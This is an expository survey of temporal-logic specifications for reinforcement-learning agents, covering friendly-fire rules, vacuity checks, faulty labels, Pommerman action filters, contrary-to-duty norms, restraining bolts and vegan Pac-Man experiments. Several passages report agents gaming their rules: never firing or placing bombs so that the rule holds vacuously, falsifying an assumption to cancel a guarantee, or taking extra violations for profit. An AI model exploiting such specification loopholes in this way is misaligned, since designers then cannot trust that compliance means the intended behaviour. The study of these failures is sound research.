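A designer can require both A and C, which rejects traces 1 and 2, or strengthen A until it guarantees C. Let *ally_near_line* mean that a teammate is in the line of fire or could reach it within two steps. An agent that satisfies G ¬(fire ∧ ally_near_line) will never hit a teammate, provided the label correctly accounts for how fast teammates can move. But the rule also forbids many shots that would not have hit a teammate, and in a crowded fight it may forbid all shots. Solving the synthesis game can show whether any strategy satisfies a draft and still wins.

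Draft C depends on attribution, or deciding who caused a hit. Checking whose bullet it was works in most cases, but gives no clear answer if the agent shoots away the barrier protecting a teammate and an enemy's bullet then gets through. A common alternative is to ask whether the hit would have happened if the agent had not fired. This requires comparing the actual match with a hypothetical one, but an LTL formula is evaluated on a single trace. A designer with a simulator could rerun the match from the same state without the shot and let the labelling function compare the two. Even then, if the agent and an enemy hit the teammate at the same step and either shot would have been fatal, neither counts as the cause under this test.

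### What the agent can know

Suppose smoke covers part of the map and the agent cannot tell whether a teammate is standing in it. Draft A does not mention what the agent sees, but it affects what the agent must see. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) calls the general principle Knowledge of Preconditions: if a condition is necessary for performing an action, then knowing that the condition holds is necessary too. In this technical sense, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation that looks the same to the agent, given everything it has observed and remembered.

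Suppose the agent fires into the smoke and no teammate is there, but the agent does not know this. Then in another possible situation, which looks the same to the agent, a teammate is in the line of fire. Since the agent has the same information in both situations, it also fires in the second and violates A. So an agent that satisfies A in every possible match fires only when it knows that the line is clear. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) gives a formal version of this argument for deterministic protocols. Acting at random does not help, because an agent that sometimes fires in the first situation will sometimes fire in the second.

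Moses illustrates the principle with a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. If the machine loses its connection to the bank, it has to turn away Alice, even though she has plenty. The rule concerns only her balance, but to be sure of following it, the machine must know the balance before paying her.

The drafts differ in how much knowledge they require. Under A, the agent has to know that the line is clear now. Under C, it has to know that no teammate will be in the bullet's path two steps later, so it needs some knowledge of where teammates are going. D requires the most knowledge, because the agent may fire only if it knows that nobody, including the enemy, will hit a teammate two steps later. An agent can almost never know that, so D is useful for counting suspicious hits afterwards but impractical as a rule to obey with certainty. If the designer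 tolerates a small probability ε of violation, the agent may also fire when a hit is possible but unlikely.

A designer can also write the agent's knowledge into the formula. With *ally_seen* for "the agent sees a teammate in its line of fire" and *clear_seen* for "the agent sees that its line of fire is clear", there are two versions:

- G ¬(fire ∧ ally_seen)
- G(fire → clear_seen)

The two versions agree when the view is good. In smoke, the version with *clear_seen* forbids the shot, while the version with *ally_seen* lets the agent fire blindly. The *ally_seen* version also gives an agent more freedom to shoot if it avoids looking.

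The specification may use information that the agent lacks. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) describes a robot that serves snacks and drinks under a rule against giving alcohol to minors. The rule refers to people's identity and age, which the robot's learning component can't observe. A separate component, the "restraining bolt", has that information. It gives the learner extra features that track the run's progress towards satisfying the formula, because otherwise the learner could not act differently at different stages. In the shooting game, the labelling function could likewise read positions from the game server while the agent sees only its screen. This makes the verdicts more accurate, but the agent still can't see through smoke.

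### The agent that never fires

Trace 5 satisfies every draft. A formula is vacuously satisfied when it holds because the situation it governs never arises. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying computer chips, gives the standard example: the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds in any system that never sends a request.

Hardware engineers have tools that check for this. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues identified the problem in 2001 and gave an efficient way to detect it. The method replaces part of the formula and checks whether the verdict changes. If no replacement changes the verdict, that part is irrelevant. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues as reporting that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes "always point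 to a real problem".

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines a version of vacuity for single traces. The method first rewrites the formula so that negations appear only directly before propositions, then replaces one proposition, along with any negation in front of it, with "false". If a trace that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the changed one, it satisfies the original vacuously.

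Draft D becomes G(¬fire ∨ XX ¬ally_hit). Replacing ¬ally_hit with "false" leaves G ¬fire. Trace 5 satisfies this, so the test correctly flags it. Replacing ¬fire with "false" instead leaves a formula that only forbids hits from step 2 onwards, and trace 2 satisfies that, although the agent did fire. The test therefore flags every match without a friendly hit, and the designer has to check which replacement triggered the warning. The test can never flag draft C, even for an agent that never fires, because C doesn't mention firing. C contains only one proposition, and replacing it leaves G false, which no trace satisfies.

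*Bounded Loops* points out that developers have no comparable tool for the hand-written checks they now apply to AI agents' work, so the same fault keeps recurring in those checks unnoticed.

Learning agents readily learn not to shoot at all. In *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025), Mukherji, Patil and colleagues trained agents in a small war game where each had three bullets. A high penalty for trying to fire without ammunition made the agent avoid shooting altogether, so they lowered it to 10 points. A penalty of 400 for getting shot made the agent hide behind mountains instead of trying to win, and halving it produced more balanced play. These were penalties rather than formulas, but an agent can satisfy a formula against friendly fire just as easily by never shooting.

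The usual remedy is to add a task clause. Ansarifard and colleagues do this for an agent that crosses a grid with bombs in it, using G ¬bomb ∧ F goal. If the run stops at the goal and the goal is not itself a bomb, they note, (¬bomb) U goal expresses the same requirement. The counterpart for the shooting game is

G ¬ally_hit_by_me ∧ F flag

An agent that hides for the whole match now violates the specification, while one that gets the flag without firing a shot satisfies it, as it should. Adding F fire instead would be a mistake, since an agent could satisfy it by shooting a wall once. Checking the two clauses separately also helps, because a combined check gives the same 0 to an agent that fails to reach the flag and one that shoots a teammate.

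### Assumptions about teammates

In trace 1 the line was clear when the agent fired, and it may seem unfair to count the hit against it. A designer can excuse such cases with a formula of the form "assumption → guarantee", which requires the guarantee only if the assumption holds. Wen and colleagues, for example, use LTL to state assumptions about the environment as well as requirements on the system. If *step_in* means "a teammate enters the path of a shot that the agent has already fired", the rule could be

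G ¬step_in → G ¬ally_hit_by_me

In trace 1 *step_in* is true at step 1. The assumption is false, so the implication is true and the agent is excused.

Unfortunately, the formula also excuses every other hit. One *step_in* anywhere in the match cancels the guarantee for the entire match, including the part before it. An agent could shoot three teammates at point-blank range and still satisfy the formula if a fourth walks into a bullet ten minutes later. The formula is also useless to a monitor because it is equivalent to F step_in ∨ G ¬ally_hit_by_me, which is a liveness property. However many teammates the agent has hit, a *step_in* may still come, so there is never a bad prefix.

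Worse, the agent can make the assumption false itself, by firing across a doorway as a teammate comes through or by pushing a teammate into the path of a bullet. If matches with an early *step_in* bring more reward because the rule no longer applies, training will favour actions that tend to lead to an early *step_in*, even if the agent does not plan them for that purpose.

One repair is (¬ally_hit_by_me) W step_in, which demands the guarantee for as long as the assumption has held. This is a safety property again, since a hit before any *step_in* is a bad prefix. But the agent is still free to do as it likes after the first *step_in*. A better repair ties each excuse to a particular shot:

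G( (fire ∧ ¬X step_in ∧ ¬XX step_in) → ¬XX ally_hit_by_me )

Every shot must now spare teammates unless one of them steps into the line during the two steps of its flight. (If several shots can be in the air at once, each needs its own *step_in* proposition.)

Even under this formula, firing across the doorway doesn't count as a violation. The designer has to either base the assumption on something the agent can't influence or also restrict the agent's conduct. The version of draft A with *ally_near_line* restricts the agent's conduct by forbidding it to fire across a doorway that a teammate is about to come through.

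### A correct formula with wrong labels

Suppose the designer settles on draft C, and the programmer of the labelling function forgets that shots take time to land. The function sets *ally_hit_by_me* when the agent fires and a teammate loses health at the same step. On trace 1 it produces these labels:

| Step | What happens | Correct label | Faulty label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent fires | {fire} | {fire} |
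| 1 | A teammate steps into the line | {ally_in_line} | {ally_in_line} |
| 2 | The shot hits the teammate | {ally_in_line, ally_hit, ally_hit_by_me} | {ally_in_line, ally_hit} |

The formula and the monitor are correct, but the trace they receive shows the agent doing nothing wrong. The same function will report a violation if the agent fires at an enemy just as someone else's bullet hits a teammate.

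Other errors are harder to notice. For example, a function might detect hits by comparing each teammate's health before and after a step. If the game deletes dead players from its list, this function would register wounds but not kills. An agent trained on these labels would be penalised for wounding a teammate but not for killing one, so training could make it more dangerous. Programmers can find such errors by staging matches in which someone wounds and kills teammates in various ways, then checking whether the label appears each time. If the labels have to come from pixels, mistakes in recognising objects add further errors.

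### Pommerman and the ActionFilter

All of these difficulties appear in Pommerman, a research version of the console game Bomberman that Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Pommerman*. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 × 11 board. In the team version, two play against two. Agents can move, stand still or place a bomb, which explodes ten steps later. Its flames spread along its row and column as far as its blast strength allows, and they kill any agent they reach, including the agent that placed the bomb and that agent's teammate. Flames also set off any other bomb they reach, and agents that have picked up the right power-up can kick bombs across the board.

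Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Skynet*, describe an agent that came second among the learning agents in the team competition at the NeurIPS 2018 conference. Each agent sees only the cells within four of its own, and the game does not show who placed a bomb, so working out whose bomb exploded is generally intractable. During training, an agent lost 0.5 points when its teammate died, regardless of who caused the death. This is draft B in the form of a penalty, and Gao and colleagues admit that it does not clearly separate an agent's own contribution. They suggest that a revised game could record the owner and the kicker of each bomb. The designer would still have to decide which of the two is responsible.

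The Skynet agent also had a hand-written component called the ActionFilter, which removed certain actions before the neural network could choose them. It had four rules:

1. Do not go to a cell that will be in flames at the next step.
2. Do not go to a "doomed" cell, from which there would be no escape given the nearby bombs and walls.
3. Do not place a bomb when the teammate is close, meaning that the distance between the two (rows plus columns) is less than their combined blast strength.
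4. Do not place a bomb on a cell that the blast of an earlier bomb covers.

With *in_flames* for "the agent's cell is in flames", *place_bomb* for "the agent places a bomb" and *ally_close* for the condition in rule 3, two of the rules translate as follows:

- Rule 1: G ¬X in_flames
- Rule 3: G ¬(place_bomb ∧ ally_close)

Rule 2 is harder to express because "no escape" refers to every way the game could continue, while LTL describes only the continuation that occurred. The labelling function therefore has to search for escape routes and supply the result as the proposition *doomed*. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of shields is that they need some approximate model of which actions are unsafe. Rules 2 and 3 are such a model, written by hand.

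Rule 3 has the same form and the same weakness as draft A. A bomb takes ten steps to explode, so a teammate who was six cells away when it was laid can easily walk into the blast. The rule also doesn't cover kicking a bomb at a teammate, which is a realistic worry because Resnick and colleagues report that some agents learned to lay bombs and kick them at opponents. But both players start with a blast strength of two, so rule 3 forbids a bomb when the teammate is three cells away behind a stone wall, where flames can't reach. Once both have a blast strength of three, a teammate five cells away in the same row counts as close but is out of sight, so the agent may not know whether the rule applies. Gao and colleagues themselves call the placement rules "crude" and suggest that looking ahead might work better.

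The filter also had a labelling error. The competition version treated moving bombs as stationary, so it could wrongly count a cell in the path of a kicked bomb as safe. This sometimes gave the proposition in Rule 2 the wrong truth value, although the rule itself was fine.

*Skynet* does not show how well the filter worked, because it contains no comparison with and without it and no count of teammates killed. There is better evidence on the part that protects the agent from its own bombs. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019), by the same four researchers, calculates that an agent that moves at random after placing a bomb on a typical starting board has about a 40% chance of dying in the explosion. Even on an empty board, the chance is 16%. At 40% per bomb, the chance of surviving eight bombs is less than 2%.

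They then trained agents against opponents that never moved. Without a module that pruned fatal actions, the agents had not won a single game after 5,000 training rounds of 80 games each. Agents trained with the module learned to win, and went on to win about 70% of team games against SimpleAgent, the rule-based player that comes with Pommerman. The module treated cells out of sight as walls, so it could fail to account for a bomb there.

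Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar filter over about 1,000 games against SimpleAgent, using the same trained network with and without it:

| | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 34.7% | 37.9% | 27.3% |
| Network with filter | 62.2% | 7.9% | 29.8% |

This is a large effect for a few lines of code, but it is an effect on the agent's own survival. None of these experiments shows whether rule 3 saves teammates. Meisheri and colleagues made the teammate blow itself up at the start of each training game so that they could tell which agent had earned the reward. Their agent then had no teammate left to hit, so it satisfied "never hit a teammate" vacuously for the rest of the game.

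They also trained a second agent without the filter or the other aids and with a live teammate. It learned not to place bombs at all, which satisfies rules 3 and 4 perfectly. Without bombs it could not break the wooden walls around it, so it stayed in its own quarter of the board. It won few games, and most of those wins came when an opponent blew itself up or the agent's teammate made the kills. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, describe learning not to place bombs as a common outcome for standard learning methods in Pommerman.

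### Friendly fire in other games

Many research games avoid the problem by making friendly fire impossible. In the capture-the-flag game of *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), players' beams have no effect on teammates. In the StarCraft battles that *Qatten* (2020) uses, the attack action targets an enemy, so an agent cannot choose to attack an ally. Agents in these games satisfy drafts A and C whatever they learn, if *fire* in draft A means a shot that could harm a teammate. Their compliance is therefore not evidence of how they would behave in a game where bullets can also hit teammates.

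Where friendly fire is possible, designers tend to discourage it through the reward. For example, *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (2026) uses a reward meant to encourage robots to aim at enemies while avoiding obstacles and accidental attacks on allies.

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested two such penalties in simulated air combat. Their standard reward gave an agent between 1 and 2 points for destroying an opponent and took away 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft. In a variant, the victim also lost 2 points. The variant is arguably justified in situations like trace 1, where the teammate could have prevented the hit by staying out of the way.

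Over 1,000 episodes of two against two, the variant reduced friendly kills, but it also slightly reduced every other kind of kill. Draws rose notably, which Selmonaj and colleagues attribute to more cautious behaviour. They concluded that accepting the risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance, and they kept the standard reward. That makes sense if the goal is to win. If the requirement is "never shoot a teammate", the variant is the better choice, although it did not eliminate friendly kills.

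## Rules with exceptions and rules for when a rule is broken

The formula G ¬hit gives the same verdict on an agent that hits one teammate by accident and helps them as on an agent that shoots its whole team. Most people would want a further rule for the accident: if you hit a teammate, stop firing and help. This is a contrary-to-duty rule, which says what to do once someone has broken another rule. With *help* for "the agent holds its fire and helps the teammate", the two rules are

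- R1: G ¬hit
- R2: G(hit → X help)

R2 never changes the verdict of the obvious specification, R1 ∧ R2. If a trace satisfies R1, *hit* is never true, so the trace satisfies R2 vacuously. If a trace contains a hit, R1 is false and so is the conjunction, whatever the agent does next. In the table, each trace continues with empty steps.

| Trace | R1 | R2 | R1 ∧ R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {}, {}, {} | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
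| {hit}, {help}, {} | violated | satisfied | violated |
| {hit}, {}, {} | violated | violated | violated |
| {hit}, {hit}, {} | violated | violated | violated |

The last three runs get steadily worse, but all score 0, so an agent trained on the conjunction gains nothing by helping after a hit. If the designer tolerates a hit in 1% of matches, the specification does not constrain the agent's behavior after the hit in those matches.

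Philosophers studied rules for when a rule is broken long before anyone trained agents on formulas. Such rules are a standard test for deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. A well-known example from 1984, the "gentle murder", says that you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently.

### Exceptions and conflicts

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses three rules about a cottage: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The third rule is an exception to the first, so a fence by the sea is allowed. The second rule applies when the first is broken. A white fence inland is still a violation, although it is better than a brown one. Treating the second rule as an exception would allow white fences everywhere.

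LTL can express exceptions, but the designer has to rewrite the original rule for each one. Suppose the agent must not fire inside its base, except at an intruder. Then G(in_base → ¬fire) becomes G((in_base ∧ ¬intruder) → ¬fire). Keeping the old formula and adding the permission as a second one does not work, because an extra conjunct cannot readmit traces that the old formula rules out.

Duties can also conflict. An agent may have to stay with a wounded teammate and also return to its flag when an alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds while a teammate is wounded, the conjunction of the two rules is false whatever the agent does. The designer can specify in the rules' conditions which duty gives way, but may not want to excuse the neglected duty completely. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, compares two kinds of conflict. A driver who speeds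 to get a dying child to hospital has done nothing to deserve a penalty. But if an agent's own actions led to the conflict, a penalty could teach it to avoid such situations.

### Norms as LTL formulas

Researchers have disagreed about whether LTL can represent norms. Guido Governatori conjectured that it cannot, while Alechina, Dastani and Logan argued that it can represent them by describing the runs that break no norm. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) found that the answer depends on what "represent" means.

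No LTL formula can mean "p is obligatory" if the formula for a norm must be true on exactly the runs that comply with that norm. Suppose some formula O did mean this. Its negation would then mean that p is not obligatory, which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run would satisfy ¬O, including the runs that satisfy O, which is impossible. The friendly-fire rule shows the same mismatch. If "hitting teammates is forbidden" is written as G ¬hit, its negation is F hit, which means that a hit actually happens. The negation of the rule should mean only that hitting teammates is permitted.

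This result does little harm in practice, because a designer who wants to train an agent only needs a formula that is true on the compliant runs. For "p is obligatory when q", that formula is G(q → p). Contrary-to-duty rules cause more trouble, because there are two ways to define compliance and neither works:

- Under **full compliance**, a run must obey every rule. Neufeld and colleagues proved that the contrary-to-duty rule is then redundant, as R2 is above.
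- Under **weak compliance**, a run may break a rule if it obeys the contrary-to-duty rule attached to it. They proved that the original rule is then redundant, except in special cases. Only R2 remains, and an agent that alternates forever between shooting a teammate and helping one satisfies it.

They tested both definitions in a small game in which a merchant crosses a forest, collects wood and ore, and sells them at a market. The merchant must avoid certain areas where bandits attack, but if attacked in one, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. An algorithm translated the norms into LTL by going through every combination of labels and forbidding those in which an obligation was not met.

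Under full compliance, the merchant could not leave home, because every route out crossed a dangerous area. Under weak compliance, its most profitable route crossed two dangerous areas, although it could have avoided the second. The merchant was meant to cross the first area, hand over the goods there, and go around the second. The researchers picked the best routes by hand instead of building a shield, so the experiment shows what the formulas permit, not what a trained agent would do.

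Exceptions caused less trouble. The algorithm correctly translated a rule that banned collecting wood but permitted taking one piece. However, it described cutting down a tree as "tree here now, wood here at the next step", so the translated rule would also forbid walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell with wood in it.

### A theorem prover for Pac-Man

The merchant did behave as desired under a "normative supervisor", a program that checks actions during play. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule normally applies but a stronger rule or an explicit permission can override it. At each step, the supervisor gives a theorem prover the current labels and the norms, and the prover works out which actions are forbidden. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent chooses among the rest. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor keeps those that conflict with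 the fewest rules.

Researchers have mostly tested such methods on "vegan" Pac-Man, which Noothigattu and colleagues introduced in 2019. In the ordinary game, Pac-Man can eat a power pellet and then, for a short time, eat ghosts for 200 points each. In the vegan version, he must not eat ghosts. This rule has the same form as G ¬hit, but the agent can score points by breaking it.

Neufeld used a grid of 5 × 3 cells with one ghost and never forbade eating it directly. The norms say that Pac-Man must be benevolent, that eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The theorem prover draws the conclusion. Besides filtering actions during play, the prover can judge them during training. One version of the agent keeps a separate estimate of future violations and looks at the score only to choose among the actions with the lowest estimate.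 The size of the penalty then makes no difference. After 9,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 test games:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone made the agent much worse at the game, because the agent had learned to play without the rule and encountered it only when an action was forbidden. Neufeld compares this to a car that plans a route along a private road and has to turn back when it gets there. With penalties alone, the agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. With both the supervisor and penalties, it ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, when it ran into the ghost just as it reached the power pellet.

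Neufeld then added a permission to eat the ghost, without changing the other norms. The agent trained with penalties went back to eating exactly 0.851 ghosts per game. Adding a conjunct to an LTL specification cannot lift a prohibition in this way.

Hatschka and colleagues replaced the theorem prover with answer set programming, a method for solving problems stated as logical rules. Each norm becomes a constraint with a level and a weight. The solver minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level first, then at each lower level in turn. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the vegan agent ate 0.031 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 under the original supervisor, and won about 91% of games with either method. "Vegetarian" Pac-Man, which may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one, ate 0.001 blue and 0.79 orange ghosts per game.

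A "weak vegan" version had to spare the blue ghost, spare the orange one until it had eaten a ghost, and stop for one move after eating any ghost. It ate 0.002 blue and 0.043 orange ghosts per game and won 89.9% of games. The drawback was the encoding, which needed many constraints even for "do not eat the ghost" because the program had to specify which moves were risky for each relative position of Pac-Man and the ghost.

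### Counting violations

Penalties during training did not at first solve the contrary-to-duty problem. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) explains that the penalty was the same however many norms an action broke. A merchant who fights the bandits breaks two norms, by being in a dangerous area and by not negotiating, while one who hands over the goods breaks only the first. Since both actions carried the same penalty, the trained merchant fought and kept its goods.

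Neufeld's remedy is to have the agent count violations. It first narrows its choices to the actions with the lowest expected number of future violating steps, then to those that break the fewest norms now, and considers profit last. With this method, the merchant handed over its goods and avoided the second dangerous area. On another map, where avoiding the second area would have forced it through two other dangerous areas, it correctly entered the second.

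However, the count only breaks ties. If an agent must either break three norms in one step or break one norm in each of two steps soon afterwards, it will generally break the three. The count also weights all norms equally, so one murder counts the same as one failure to be gentle.

Running a theorem prover at every step is slow. Neufeld avoided this by computing in advance the number of violations for every relevant combination of labels and actions. This precomputation took 484 milliseconds and cut training time for 500 games from 733 milliseconds to 3. But the table of combinations grows exponentially with the number of propositions, and the logic cannot express deadlines such as "help within ten steps".

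### Restraining bolts that punish violations

Temporal logic handles deadlines easily, which is one reason the same group returned to it. The original restraining bolt, which kept the drinks robot from serving minors, rewards the agent when its run so far satisfies an LTLf formula. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) showed that this backfires with conditional norms.

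The formula G(at_tree → ¬extract) forbids the merchant to cut down trees. The merchant satisfies it, and earns r points, at every step where it is not cutting one down. In the example, each resource brings 50 points when the merchant extracts it and 100 at the market, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. No value of r works here. The merchant leaves the tree alone only if r exceeds 103.1, but if r is above 60.0, it does better by staying with the bandits and failing to escape 15 times, because a longer run earns more rewards.

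They instead penalise violations. Each norm has a formula describing its violation and a separate penalty, and the formula's automaton resets after each violation so that it can detect the next one. With penalties of 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there, the merchant learned the desired behaviour. Exceptions are handled by returning the lost points. The merchant loses 100 points for cutting down a tree, but gets them back if it has no wood.

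The same method can rank the friendly-fire traces. If a hit carries a penalty of 100 points and each failure to help adds another 40, the four traces in the first table receive penalties of 0, 100, 140 and 280 points. But this again gives the hit a numerical penalty, with the drawbacks of any penalty, and the researchers had to find their penalties by trial and error.

The following year, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced trial and error with a calculation. The designer only ranks the norms, and the method has three steps:

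1. Find every policy that is optimal for some combination of penalties.
2. Among these, select the policy that minimises expected violations of the top norm, then of the next norm, and so on, with the agent's own task last.
3. Use linear programming to find the smallest penalties that make this policy the best one overall.

They proved that an agent with an optimal policy for these penalties respects the ranking. The guarantee applies to discounted violations, so later violations count for less. For the merchant who must avoid danger and negotiate if attacked, the calculation gave penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 instead of 5 and 120.

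In another test, reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding danger, and every route led through a dangerous area. The penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering danger. The more important norm got the smaller penalty because the penalty needed also depends on what the agent can gain by breaking the norm. A designer who guessed penalties from importance alone could easily get them wrong. But calculating the penalties for these two norms on one small map took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

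### Neural-network agents

That calculation is infeasible for larger games. In 2026, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, combined restraining bolts with neural networks and searched for good penalties by training agents with many different ones.

They also gave up ranking the norms strictly. If avoiding collisions ranks strictly first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Their search therefore scores each policy by a weighted sum of its game score and its compliance with each norm. The weights increase tenfold from one rank to the next, so a large improvement on a minor norm can make up for a slight loss on a major one. When they raised this factor, compliance with the top norm improved slightly, but compliance with the lower one became much worse.

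The maze had 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Besides the vegan norm, the experiments used a "hungry" norm, which requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100 and takes priority over the vegan norm. A contrary-to-duty norm requires Pac-Man to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. The table shows averages over 20 trained agents, each playing 10,000 games. DQN and PPO are two standard methods for training neural-network agents.

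| Norms | Method | Ghosts eaten per game | Games breaking "hungry" | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 64.7% | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93.1% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89.2% | 839 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.093 | 40.6% | 18.1% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 3.6% | 81.7% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan, stop | PPO | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90.0% | 1,030 |

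With PPO, the agent resolved the conflict almost perfectly by eating about one ghost per game, the minimum the hungry norm allows. It also obeyed the contrary-to-duty norm, stopping after all but about three in every 1,000 ghosts it ate. This is the closest any of these Pac-Man studies comes to "if you hit a teammate, stop firing and help". However, stopping for a turn usually loses the agent a single point, whereas helping a teammate in a firefight could lose it the match.

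DQN failed to resolve the conflict. Its agents ate a ghost in at most 9% of games and broke the hungry norm in 41%. In the other half, their score must have stayed below 100, the norm's deadline, so they satisfied the norm only because they played badly.

When the agents had to learn from the game's images, they still obeyed the vegan norm, eating an average of 0.0009 ghosts per game, but training failed for all the sets with conflicting norms. Even in these runs, the labels came from the game itself. The search also required a lot of computation, with five agents trained for each of 100 combinations of penalties per set of norms. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so the search takes about 2,500 core-hours for each of the harder sets.

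### Ranked and weighted formulas

A defender of temporal logic can reply that the trouble comes from joining R1 and R2 with ∧. In minimum-violation planning, the designer keeps the formulas separate and gives each a rank or a weight, and a program searches for the plan that violates them least. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) resolved conflicts between weighted LTL norms this way, and Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023) planned with ranked temporal formulas. Neufeld and colleagues object that these methods need a model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks.

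Ranking R1 above R2 puts the friendly-fire traces in the right order, provided the program counts violations. If it only records whether each formula is true, the traces {hit}, {} and {hit}, {hit} tie, because both violate both formulas. Under a strict ranking, the agent can't accept even the slightest extra risk of a hit to help any number of teammates, so it might never fire. With weights of 100 for a hit and 40 for a failure to help, three failures to help outweigh one hit, which some designers would find unacceptable.

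The two sides have moved closer than their claims suggest. The 2024 restraining bolt is a list of weighted temporal formulas, and it comes from researchers who had shown that a single conjunction fails. They still disagree with defenders of temporal logic about how much the formulas can handle on their own. Ranks and penalties lie outside the logic, and the penalties may need recalculating whenever the game's rewards change.

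Norms that depend on other norms are harder to handle. If anyone permitted to pick up wood is also permitted to cut it, a deontic theorem prover derives the second permission from the first. A designer who writes temporal formulas has to work out such consequences and keep them up to date, which Neufeld warns invites human error. However, Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method is cumbersome for duties such as "see to it that the child stays dry", where the agent has to anticipate rain, and they suggest adding temporal logic for these.

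The experiments so far do not show which approach is best. Researchers at TU Wien ran nearly all of them, in Pac-Man and the merchant game, with at most a handful of norms at a time. Driving would be a much harder test, because dozens of traffic rules have exceptions and conflict with one another. Neufeld and colleagues leave it for future work.

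## How well people read and write temporal formulas

Somebody has to check that each formula expresses the requirement. Researchers often claim that temporal logic makes this easy because every symbol in a formula has a definition, unlike the millions of numbers in a neural network. Siu and colleagues looked for evidence by searching for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability. They found 25 that described formal specifications as interpretable by people. Three of these cited supporting work from the social sciences, and none had asked anyone except its own authors to interpret a formula.

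### Predicting what a formula allows

To test the claim, Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each participant judged 30 cases, picked at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position in a grid version of capture the flag and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's moves. To win, blue has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stand still. Participants chose between three answers:

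- The formula is valid: blue wins under every plan that satisfies it.
- The formula is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- The formula is invalid because blue can lose under a plan that satisfies it.

The word "every" makes this difficult. In a simplified version of the game, suppose blue has to reach the flag within 30 steps without ever coming within one cell of a red player. Let r be blue's distance from the nearest red player and d its distance from the flag. The formula

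G[0,20](r > 1) ∧ F[0,30](d < 1)

looks sensible, and it is easy to find a winning plan that satisfies it. But its first part applies only up to step 20. A plan that runs into a red player at step 25 and reaches the flag at step 28 also satisfies the formula, so the formula is invalid.

On average, participants judged 45% of their cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Someone who picked one of the three answers at random would have scored 33%.

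Participants saw the formulas as symbols, as English text with each condition on its own line, and as decision trees. They liked the text best, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, although even the longest had only 49 symbols. Unfamiliar notation can't fully explain the low scores, because the text version contained no symbols.

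Participants also leaned towards answering "valid". Most of their answers were correct for valid formulas, but most were wrong for formulas that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking after finding one winning plan. For a safety requirement, wrongly answering "valid" is the worse error, because the reviewer approves a formula that permits the harm.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who were familiar with the field were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. All the participants were new to this task, and the researchers do not claim that the scores predict how well people would validate a real robot.

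### Drawing examples before answering

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tested whether people do better if they have to work out some examples first. Each of the 55 participants judged ten formulas as valid or invalid. The game resembled the simplified one above, with blue winning by reaching a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player.

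One group only answered "valid" or "invalid". The other two first had to draw runs that satisfied the formula, either three winning runs before answering "valid" or one losing run before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a monitor rejected any run that violated the formula.

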